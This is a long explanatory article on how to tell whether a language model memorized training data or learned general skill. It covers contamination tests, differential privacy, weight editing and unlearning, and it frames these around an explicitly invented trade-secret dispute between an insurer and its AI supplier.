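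Newer models have made part of the study out of date. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobby leaderboard, records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal over whole games. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 all score 98% or more, compared with 91.9% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The site warns that it has few games for most models. Most games reach positions that aren't in game databases well before they end, so these models are mostly following the rules on boards they have never seen. But ordinary games hardly ever produce positions that resemble randomly scattered pieces, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether the newer models would still fail on those.

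On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in 2023, makes legal moves 99.6% of the time, while the related gpt-3.5-turbo does so 47.8% of the time. The two models presumably share much of their training, so the weaker result may come from chatbot training or the form of the prompt rather than a lack of chess knowledge. A supplier's expert could make the same argument about any test that a model fails.

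*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play chess against each other without a list of legal moves. Illegal moves and formatting errors clustered late in the games. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament that started from 20 popular openings. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests that the strong players had not been relying on one memorized line. Rankings did differ between types of game. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but eighth at poker, where GPT-5.2 won. An examiner should therefore test a model on the kind of work in dispute, because a good result elsewhere may not carry over.

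### Rewording code problems step by step

Chess has an enormous supply of new positions, but for most other work, testers have to alter existing problems. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learned or Memorized?* with eight coding models and 19 public benchmarks. They assumed that small changes to a problem make a model's performance drop suddenly if it memorized the answer, and gradually if it understands the problem.

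For each problem they made a series of increasingly altered versions. They paraphrased written descriptions with another model, and in code they gave more and more of the variables random names. The model answered each version three times. The score for the problem is the largest fall between neighbouring versions:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_j\,(m_j-m_{j+1})$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's average performance on version $j$, and the original is version 0. A model with success rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% and 0% on the six versions has a sensitivity of 1.0. A model with rates of 100%, 100%, 67%, 67%, 33% and 33% has a sensitivity of only 0.33, although it also fails most of the time on the last two versions. Djiré and colleagues use these scores to measure what they call the memorization advantage, the gap between a model's performance on material it has seen and on similar material it hasn't.

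| Task | Usual sensitivity | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Below 0.4 | StarCoder, about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark |
| Writing tests for code | 0.4 to 0.7 | None |
| Repairing programs | 0.5 to 0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Finding security flaws | 0.4 to 0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |
| Summarizing code | Below 0.3 | None |

According to the study, StarCoder's training data included both APPS and CodeContest. This is a good explanation for the most striking score, StarCoder's on APPS, but StarCoder showed no comparable jump on CodeContest. The method seems to have detected one known case of training on a benchmark and missed another.

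The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. Defects4J and CVEFixes scored low, although researchers had long suspected that they were contaminated. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalized from these datasets instead of memorizing them. They also suggest that a model that has seen very many copies of a problem may learn to tolerate small changes to it, in which case the score would be low because the model had memorized the problem so well. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would also score zero. High scores are ambiguous too, since a model may fail on the altered version only because it never learned enough about the subject.

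The method lacks a matched control. An examiner who wanted to use it in a dispute should run the same alterations on problems that the model can't have seen, and compare the two sets of scores. One of the 19 benchmarks, LBPP, would suit older models, because its makers wrote its 161 problems to be absent from training data at its release in July 2024. The eight models are small by current standards, with 7 to 33 billion weights, so their particular scores are weak evidence of how today's best coding systems would perform.

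### A contamination audit that lacked controls

Missing controls are a more serious problem in a March 2026 audit whose headline figure looks very useful for litigation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) examined MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, using six models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

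They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% were contaminated. This is a reasonable estimate of the share of questions that are easy to find online, but it doesn't show that any model trained on them.

Next they had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions in two ways, by paraphrasing them and by describing the main people or things in them without naming them. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Law and ethics fell furthest, by nearly 20 points each, but each subject had only about 17 questions. The paper reports the fall on the indirect versions as 7.0 points when averaged by model and 11.5 when averaged by subject. GPT-4o did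 nearly nine points better on its own paraphrases than on the originals, and a model under test should not have written them.

In the third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question and asked the models to restore it. On average, the models restored enough to flag 72.5% of the questions as memorized, which is the headline figure. Reddy and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing from a whole vocabulary, but a fluent model doesn't guess at random. Most people could fill in the missing word in "the mitochondria produce the cell's ___". To find the false-positive rate, a tester would have to hide words in newly written questions and see how many the models restored. Without that rate, the 72.5% figure is not evidence of memorization.

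DeepSeek-R1 restored none of the 513 hidden words, while the other models restored half or more. It also answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. It seems more likely that the software failed to read the model's answers than that, as Reddy and Karmakar suggest, the model had memorized the concepts but not the wording.

### How far one training example carries

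Most altered-problem tests make one kind of change, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, used test problems at five distances from the same training example. (This is a different Zhang from the one who measured counterfactual memorization.) They taught 64 programming problems to a model with 4 billion weights by fine-tuning it on worked solutions, by reinforcement learning that rewarded it whenever its own program passed the tests, or by putting the solved example in the prompt.

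A method that memorizes more tends to look better at everything else, so the comparison is between versions of the model that did about equally well on the training problems. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Problem | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning | Solved example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, in Python | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
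| Same problem, in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| Same task, told as a new story | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| Different problem of the same type | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
| Unrelated problem | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

Fine-tuning on solutions, reinforcement learning, and putting a solved example in the prompt give similar results on the training problems. When the same task was given a new story, the model fine-tuned on solutions lost almost all of its improvement, because it had mostly learned to recognise the original wording. In C++, 17.6% of its programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The solved example still helped when the story changed, but it made the model worse on different problems.

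The models are small, and part of the result did not hold when Zhang and colleagues used 256 problems instead of 64. Reinforcement learning kept its lead on the closest variants but lost it on different problems. The general decline with distance did hold, including in a second model with 8 billion weights.

In a dispute, the column for the model before training is the most useful part of the design. Suppose a supplier fine-tuned its model on an insurer's files and kept the earlier version. The insurer's expert could test both versions on claims from the files, first with the format changed, then with the people and accident replaced but the same settlement rule in force, and finally on unrelated claims. If the fine-tuned version applies the rule to the new stories much more often than the earlier version does, it learned something from the files. Under most altered-problem tests, this would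 count as skill, even though the rule is the insurer's secret.

### Skill that grows out of rote learning

All these tests treat recall and skill as opposites and count whatever survives a change of wording as skill. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a model can build skill on memorized facts. They invented facts, such as the names of people's mothers, and had a model with 1.5 billion weights memorize 100 of them for each of five relations. They replaced words like "mother" with a meaningless marker, so the model learned only that "Gene Finley [X]" leads to "Cody Ross".

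Then they fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of the same facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" With 50 facts per relation, one way of phrasing the question and a single pass through the data, it answered correctly 76% of the time on phrasings it hadn't trained on. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. In a test with facts about authors, training on a single question about a single fact gave about the same accuracy after eight passes.

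More rote learning improved the later result. In the author test, with 50 facts in the second stage, accuracy on new phrasings was 35% after three passes of memorizing, 89% after six and 98% after ten. Wu and colleagues found similar behaviour in eight models with up to 14 billion weights. Memorizing first worked less well when the model had to reason with the facts. Memorizing "A is the mother of B" and then training on some reversed examples raised accuracy on other reversed questions from zero to only 26%.

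A model that answers a reworded question correctly may still have memorized the answer, so a supplier can't use correct answers to paraphrased or translated questions to show that a confidential fact came from another source. A model that had memorized a client's records under internal codes might also start answering plain questions about them after fine-tuning on a few examples. The experiment used simple pairs of names, not real company records, but a company that sends coded files to a supplier shouldn't assume that the codes protect them.

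### Results that no document contained

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can do more than recall. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

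The model can't have copied a published disproof, because the problem had been open for eighty years, and mathematicians don't usually leave solutions to such problems unpublished. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because a long, correct proof is as unlikely to come out by chance as a long verbatim passage. The model surely drew on theorems and techniques it had learned from documents, as a human mathematician would, but it had to put them together itself.

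A supplier could show this to a court to rebut the claim that language models only repeat what they have read. It would not help much against the insurer, because carrying out new mathematics shows what a model can do, while the insurer's complaint is about where one answer came from. The model may be able to work out a good settlement policy and still have learned this one from the files. The judges in the conveyor case likewise cared more about what the defendants had done than about what competent outsiders could have done. Skill also can't explain arbitrary details, such as the insurer's choice of ten days and $8,000 when nine days and $7,500 would have worked about as well.

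General skill matters to the case mainly if it would have produced the rule without the insurer's files. Training a version of the model without those files can test this. Suppose that version produces both the ten days and the $8,000 once in 1,000 tries, and the supplier's model produces them 900 times. The two versions have the same general skill, so skill can't explain the difference. If both produced them 900 times, the supplier would have a good defence without needing the Erdős example.

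## Removing memorized content while keeping skill

A company that proves a supplier's model has learned its secret will usually want the secret removed, while the supplier will want to keep the general skill the model gained from the same files. Whether engineers can do both matters to a judge choosing a remedy. It is also the hardest test of the distinction between skill and specific content, because the two may differ and still depend on the same weights.

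Engineers have tried to separate skill from memorized content before, during and after training. Their methods are good at removing exact wording but much worse at removing facts without damaging the model. None of the experiments below tried to remove a rule like the insurer's.

### Why rare cases are worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model may need to memorize unusual training examples to reach the best possible accuracy. The classical advice in machine learning was to avoid fitting every unusual example, because such examples were thought to teach a model little about new cases.

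Suppose an insurer trains a program on 10,000 old claims to send each new claim to one of ten departments. The old claims include 100 unusual ones, each the only one of its kind, such as a piano that fell off a ferry. Half of these kinds each turn up about once in 10,000 claims, and the other half once in a million. The next 10,000 claims will probably include about 50 of the more common kinds and at most one or two of the rarer kinds. A program that memorized the right department for every unusual claim will get those 50 right, while a program that memorized none will have to guess and will get about 45 of them wrong.

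Memorizing the rarer half is nearly useless. But a program that has seen one claim of each kind can't tell which kinds will come back, so it has to memorize all 100 to get the benefit. Feldman proved a general version of this:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong})$$

The factor $\tau_1$ depends on how common the rare kinds are and how many examples there are. Feldman works out the case of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one the program gets wrong lowers its accuracy by at least 0.47/50,000. With ten equally likely answers, a program that only guesses at these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9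 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of 15%.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments on image classification supported Feldman's theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey counts its result as support too. The survey also warns that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets, and that memorizing can hurt when many training labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a model combine features that appeared only separately in its training data.

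Feldman's theorem is about memorizing answers, not wording. To handle the piano claim, the program has to remember the department, but it doesn't need the customer's letter. If the theory carries over to language models, removing exact wording should reduce accuracy only a little, while removing rare facts should reduce it a lot. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this.

### Cleaning the data first

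The simplest precaution is to remove duplicates before training. Software finds passages that appear many times and keeps one copy of each. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* describes two studies from 2022. Lee and co-authors found that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced training text less often. Kandpal and co-authors found that attacks on private data succeeded mainly because of repeated sequences, and that retraining without the repeats greatly reduced the risk. Newer software has cut the work of deduplication from weeks to hours, so processing time is no longer much of a reason to skip it.

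Deduplication often improves skill as well. The survey reports that models trained on heavily filtered and deduplicated web text could outperform models trained on hand-picked collections. But some repetition is useful. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), models that saw repeated text predicted new text better than models trained on deduplicated data. These models had 360 million and 1.7 billion weights and were trained on a mixture of web text and short stories. The paper's own method, which isolates memorization of repeated text within the network during training, reduced memorization and kept the benefit of repetition, although the paper presents this as a proof of concept.

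Deduplication would do little to stop a model from learning the settlement rule. If 300 letters apply the rule to 300 different accidents, software that compares wording will keep them all. Software that compares meaning would probably remove some, but it would have to keep others for the model to learn anything about such letters. Because deduplication has to happen before training, a court that ordered it as a remedy would be requiring the supplier to retrain the model.

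### Skipping tokens during training

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the training objective with a "goldfish loss", which leaves a random selection of tokens out of the error calculation. Those tokens remain in the model's input, but training never adjusts the weights to make them more probable. If the model later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each omitted token without having been trained to produce it there.

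Suppose training skips one token in four, and the model can guess a skipped token half the time from general skill. A passage of 50 tokens has about 12 skipped tokens, so the chance of reciting it correctly is $0.5^{12}$, or about 1 in 4,000. Training has to skip the same tokens each time the passage recurs, because otherwise the model would eventually learn all of them from different copies.

Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with billions of weights this way and found much less extractable text, with little or no effect on benchmark scores. *Apertus* (2025) used the method to train a family of open models at full scale. In test models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, trained from scratch, the goldfish loss kept word-for-word recall low at every size.

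The drop in performance is easier to see in fine-tuning, which the insurer is more likely to be doing. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, models had memorization rates of 12.2% at 2.8 billion weights and 25.7% at 70 billion. A goldfish-style penalty cut the average rates to between 4% and 8%, but the models scored about 4 to 5.5 points below the best results of ordinary fine-tuning. The study's own penalty, which works on short runs of words, did better on every model except one.

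A model trained with the goldfish loss can still learn a fact or rule that appears in many differently worded documents, such as the insurer's letters, because the tokens left out of the loss differ from one document to the next.

### A method that only adds memorization

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, built a training method in which a single number, $\alpha$, controls the pressure on a model to memorize:

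$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{sharpened}}$$

The standard part is the usual training error. The sharpened part is the same error calculated at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates the model's preferences, so training mostly reinforces predictions the model already favours. Despite its name, the dial can't reduce memorization below the normal level, because at $\alpha=0$ the model simply trains normally. Zhang and Emami say the method is not a privacy safeguard.

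They used it to test whether memorizing more affects skill. For each of five benchmarks, they added 50 questions with their answers to the training data and kept 950 others out. They repeated this with six models ranging from 82 million to 27 billion weights. Increasing $\alpha$ raised accuracy on the planted questions in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 10 percentage points on average for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

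This is decent evidence that a model can memorize more answers without losing skill. But fifty questions is a very small number, and removing answers the model has already memorized may still harm its skill.

### Differential privacy

Deduplication and the goldfish loss both target repeated wording. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one source can change the model, whatever the source contains. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. Take two training collections, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one includes a source the other lacks. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $S$,

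$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon=1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so including a source can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as probable, apart from that allowance.

Suppose again that a model trained without the insurer's files would produce both the ten days and the $8,000 once in 1,000 tries. If the supplier trained with $\varepsilon=1$ and treated all the insurer's files as one source, its model would produce both at most about 2.7 times in 1,000, averaged over possible training runs.

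The usual way to get this guarantee is to limit how much any one source can change the weights at each training update, then add enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

The noise added in differentially private training leaves what the model would have learned about equally well without any one source, which is close to a formal version of general knowledge. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) makes a similar connection for copyright, based on the clean room, where engineers develop a product without seeing the original. Cohen proves that if a user would be unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it, they are also unlikely to copy it using a model trained on it with differential privacy. The proof requires a dataset deduplicated by work, so that a novel doesn't also appear in a second edition or a translation.

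Cohen also shows why the guarantee has to cover the whole model. An earlier proposal, near access-freeness, limited how much each answer could depend on a copyrighted work. A user could get around it by asking many questions and recovering a little of the text each time. Differential privacy limits what the weights can reveal, so asking more questions doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Differential privacy does not match trade secret law exactly. If two insurers hold the same secret rule, a guarantee that covers each insurer separately no longer hides it. Differential privacy also blocks learning that the law allows. For example, the Third Circuit let the conveyor engineers keep know-how that came from a single employer.

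### What counts as one source

Developers often apply the guarantee to each record separately, but a company or author usually contributes many records, and the guarantee is weaker for those records as a group. If training protects one record at $\varepsilon$, the basic calculation gives only a $k\varepsilon$ guarantee for $k$ records from the same owner. Suppose the supplier protects each of the insurer's letters at $\varepsilon=1$, and ten letters apply the settlement rule. The guarantee then allows the ten letters together to make an output up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, so an output that had one chance in 22,000 could become nearly certain.

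In the 240,173 Enron Corporation emails that Chua and colleagues used, the typical sender had written 2 emails and the busiest had written 5,049. A privacy guarantee for each email would therefore have given the busiest sender almost no protection.

Google's VaultGemma, the best-known private model, has this weakness. It has 1 billion weights and was trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which means that training on a sequence can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 7.4. But a long document fills several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with the guarantee covering each copy separately. For a short document repeated seven times, the basic calculation gives a limit of $e^{14}$,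 or about 1.2 million. More exact calculations give lower figures, but the protection is still far weaker than "differentially private" suggests.

An examiner who hears that phrase should therefore ask for both $\varepsilon$ and the unit. The unit must be everything the insurer supplied in the insurer's case, and every copy of every work in a novelist's.

Protecting larger units reduces accuracy. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with a privacy guarantee for each sender. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon=1$. On book summaries, with a guarantee for each book, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3.

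The Enron data had about 18,000 senders, so hiding one of them took relatively little noise. A supplier with 20 insurers as clients would need enough noise to hide a twentieth of its data. Its model would probably learn almost nothing from any insurer's files, so the supplier would have little reason to use them.

### What privacy costs in facts

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by prompting models with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether they produced the next 50. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, reproduced none of the passages, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without it reproduced some. The researchers also compared VaultGemma's skills with those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

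| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% |

Factual recall fell the most. The small drop on the social situations test is partly misleading, because random guessing among its three options scores about a third. The ordinary model was also trained with a newer recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

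*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private models state false facts in place of the ones they failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. When models were asked to write Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of the claims made by VaultGemma, a private model, and 50.4% of those made by Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although it was released in 2019, before the articles were written. VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles but gained almost nothing from them.

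Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon=30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances in total. The formal guarantee at $\varepsilon=13$ is weak, since it lets one training record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 400,000. In this experiment, though, the noise added during training blocked even facts repeated too often to count as one source's secret.

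Feldman had predicted this kind of loss, reasoning that a program that can't memorize individual examples will do worse on rare cases. He also noted that the loss is greatest for groups with few examples.

It would suit the insurer better if a supplier trained normally on public text and added differential privacy only when fine-tuning on clients' files. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning left a model's earlier knowledge roughly intact. Sinha and colleagues warn that this approach leaves everyone in the original training data unprotected. That would matter to a novelist whose books were in that data, but it would not affect the insurer because its files were never included.

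### Editing a finished model

Most disputes begin after training, when the only choices are to train again or to change the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) report the most informative attempt at changing the weights. They measured how much a model's error changes when its weights move slightly in different directions. The error rises steeply in some directions, a property called high curvature, and hardly changes in others.

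For a single memorized passage, some directions in the model's weights are very steep, meaning that a small change along them makes the model stop reproducing the passage. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look mostly flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on, such as those for ordinary grammar, stay steep. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove memorized passages while keeping the skills that many texts share.

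Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B to estimate the average curvature. They sorted the components of the weights in three of the model's 32 layers from steep to flat, kept the steepest ones that together accounted for 60% of the curvature, and set the rest to zero. The share of a set of memorized passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

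| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged arithmetic specifically. When asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On a harder test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized its sums or has a fragile mechanism for calculating that the edit broke. Either way, arithmetic is a general skill by any legal standard, and the edit reduced the model's performance on it by up to a third.

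The loss of facts follows Feldman's pattern. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. An edit like this might remove a confidential figure that appeared in one or two files. It would be less likely to remove the settlement rule, because a model that had applied the rule to thousands of claims during training would probably use directions that many texts share.

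Editing works best when the memorized content is useless. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels. The edit cut the share of random labels the classifier repeated from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Unlike those labels, a rare fact about a company is useful to anyone who asks about that company.

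### Unlearning, and whether the content comes back

The curvature edit can be made without specifying which passages to remove, unlike machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on particular data. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that looks for weights to switch off so that the model does badly on a list of passages and well on everything else.

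| Method | Memorized passages like those on the list | Historical quotations not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The figures are the shares that the model still reproduced exactly. Unlearning mostly removed the kind of text it was shown, so a claimant who wanted the supplier to unlearn its files would have to hand them over again, and any it missed might stay memorized. The curvature edit also depended on some examples, because Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

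Unlearning can itself leave traces. After unlearning with BalancedSubnet, the model wrote mostly nonsense when given a passage it had memorized, and sometimes when given ordinary text. A competitor who got nonsense only on questions about one insurer could guess that the supplier had removed that insurer's files.

Neither method clearly erased the memorized text. When Merullo and colleagues repeated the test with the prompts in a different position, the average length of text reproduced exactly roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. They don't claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect it would tend to resurface after further training. This is plausible because fine-tuning on one novelist's books revived text from other authors' books that chatbot training had suppressed.

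Prompting the edited model is therefore not enough to check a removal. An expert could also fine-tune it briefly on unrelated insurance documents, repeat the test with matched controls, and compare the result with that of a version never trained on the files. If the content returns only in the edited model, the supplier has hidden it rather than removed it.

Some methods leave the weights unchanged. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), for example, adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates text. A supplier can add such a control quickly, but the memorized content stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the control. Zhang and Emami cite studies that found different internal signals for recalled and newly composed text. These signals might help an examiner recognise recall, but recognising memorized content is much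 easier than removing it. Memorized text is probably spread across many weights, so switching off a few neurons is unlikely to remove it.

### Whether there is anything to separate

All these methods assume that a model's general knowledge and its specific content are at least partly distinct. One way to look for the distinction is to see which develops first. In a 2026 study, Jian and Manning tracked GPT-2's predictions during training for two classes of verbs, one including "give" and "sell" and the other "go" and "walk". Predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within each class did. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learned the abstract classes before the individual verbs, partly because a simple program that counted words showed the opposite order.

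*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) applied the same measurements to simulated learners that could only memorize. Each learner kept a separate tally for every verb and shared nothing between verbs, so it could not form a class. Each began by treating all next words as equally likely, and the researchers varied how much evidence it took to change this. When a little evidence was enough, individual verbs drew apart first in at least 98% of runs. When it took a lot, classes drew apart first in 70% of runs and individual verbs in 17%.

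So a learner with no abstractions can produce the pattern that Jian and Manning took as evidence of abstraction. This is partly because a class counts as distinct once its verbs are consistently closer to each other than to the other class, however small the difference, while individual verbs have to differ by a fixed amount. Houghton and Kapatsinski's result means that a supplier can't use the order in which abilities appeared in its model's saved versions to show that the model learned general principles first. They don't claim that GPT-2 only memorizes.

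Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, give better evidence that general knowledge comes first. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and kept some valid strings out of the training data. Early on, the models' predictions improved equally for trained and unseen strings, up to about the level that perfect knowledge of the grammar would allow. With much longer training, the larger models gave the trained strings even higher probabilities and did worse on the unseen ones. This suggests that a supplier could sometimes avoid memorization without losing skill by stopping training early. But the grammar was so simple that a learner that had only memorized which tokens can follow each token would probably also have done well on the unseen strings. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott also describe the change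 from generalization to memorization as gradual.

Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that a model's knowledge of a verb class may be part of its knowledge of each verb and not a separate layer, because part of what it knows about "give" is what "give" shares with "sell". Similarly, the model's general knowledge of the rule for settling small claims may consist partly of what it learned from this insurer's claims, with no set of weights that holds only what came from the insurer.

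If so, an order to delete the rule and keep the skill may not correspond to any particular change in the weights. A judge could still make the order definite by defining it in terms of the model's behaviour. The supplier would have to show that the model follows the rule no more often than a model trained without the files, and that this remains true after further fine-tuning.

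## A worked examination of a vendor's model and a client's methods

A judge can order a supplier to stop its model from following a client's rule only after someone has shown that the model learned the rule. The insurer's dispute with its supplier depends on showing this, and searching for copied text helps little. The dispute and all its numbers are invented, but the fear that a supplier's model will learn a client's methods is real, and in 2026 it led to a public quarrel between AI companies and their customers.

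### The fear that suppliers learn from customers

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has got it for nothing. In *The Reverse Information Paradox* (2026), Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues that companies buying AI have the opposite problem, because they pay for a model and must also reveal their own knowledge to make it useful. He thinks much of that knowledge leaks through the corrections people make when the model is wrong.

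Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells the remedy Nadella recommends, a private cloud with software for switching between models. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, made a similar charge the same month and has a similar commercial interest. They could still be right, but Nadella gives no example of a customer's method turning up in a competitor's answers. Even so, the fear has led some large customers, including Nvidia and Booz Allen Hamilton, to demand new guarantees or cut back their use of the models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears*.

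Dinneen and Vagle worry that a supplier will use what it learns from customers to enter their markets, though they say it is unclear whether any supplier does this now. Today a supplier would have to store customers' data and use it in a later training run. They expect newer methods to update a model directly from its conversations without storing any data, so a promise to delete data would give much less protection.

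The technology lawyer Evan Brown describes an example closer to the insurer's in *Customer data for AI use* (2026). A manufacturer gives a supplier twenty years of equipment records, and the supplier removes every name and serial number. The supplier's model can still learn which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks later, and other manufacturers can then get the same warning. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" because no document has left the supplier. McCabe describes a hypothetical bank whose transaction data and corrections improve a fraud detector, which the vendor then sells to the bank's competitors. McCabe says the example reflects contracts he has seen in financial services.

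OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they do not train on business customers' data (Forlini, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, 2026), though many security experts suspect that suppliers have subtler ways to learn. Much of the 2026 dispute was about storage. Anthropic began keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, which it considers essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, which is meant to detect misuse while the data stays under the customer's control.

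Friedman, in *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses*, objects that Nadella conflates processing data, keeping it, learning from it and training a model on it. The distinction is useful to an examiner because a 30-day log shows that a supplier had the chance to learn something, but only a test of the model can show whether the model learned it.

### What the contracts promise and leave open

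The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | May not train models on what customers put in or get out | Will not use the same material to "develop or improve" its services unless the customer explicitly agrees |
| Feedback about the service | May use it without obligation | May use it without restriction or payment |
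| Damages for breach of confidence | No lost profits, and no more than the last 12 months' fees | Lost profits count, but the total is no more than the last 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
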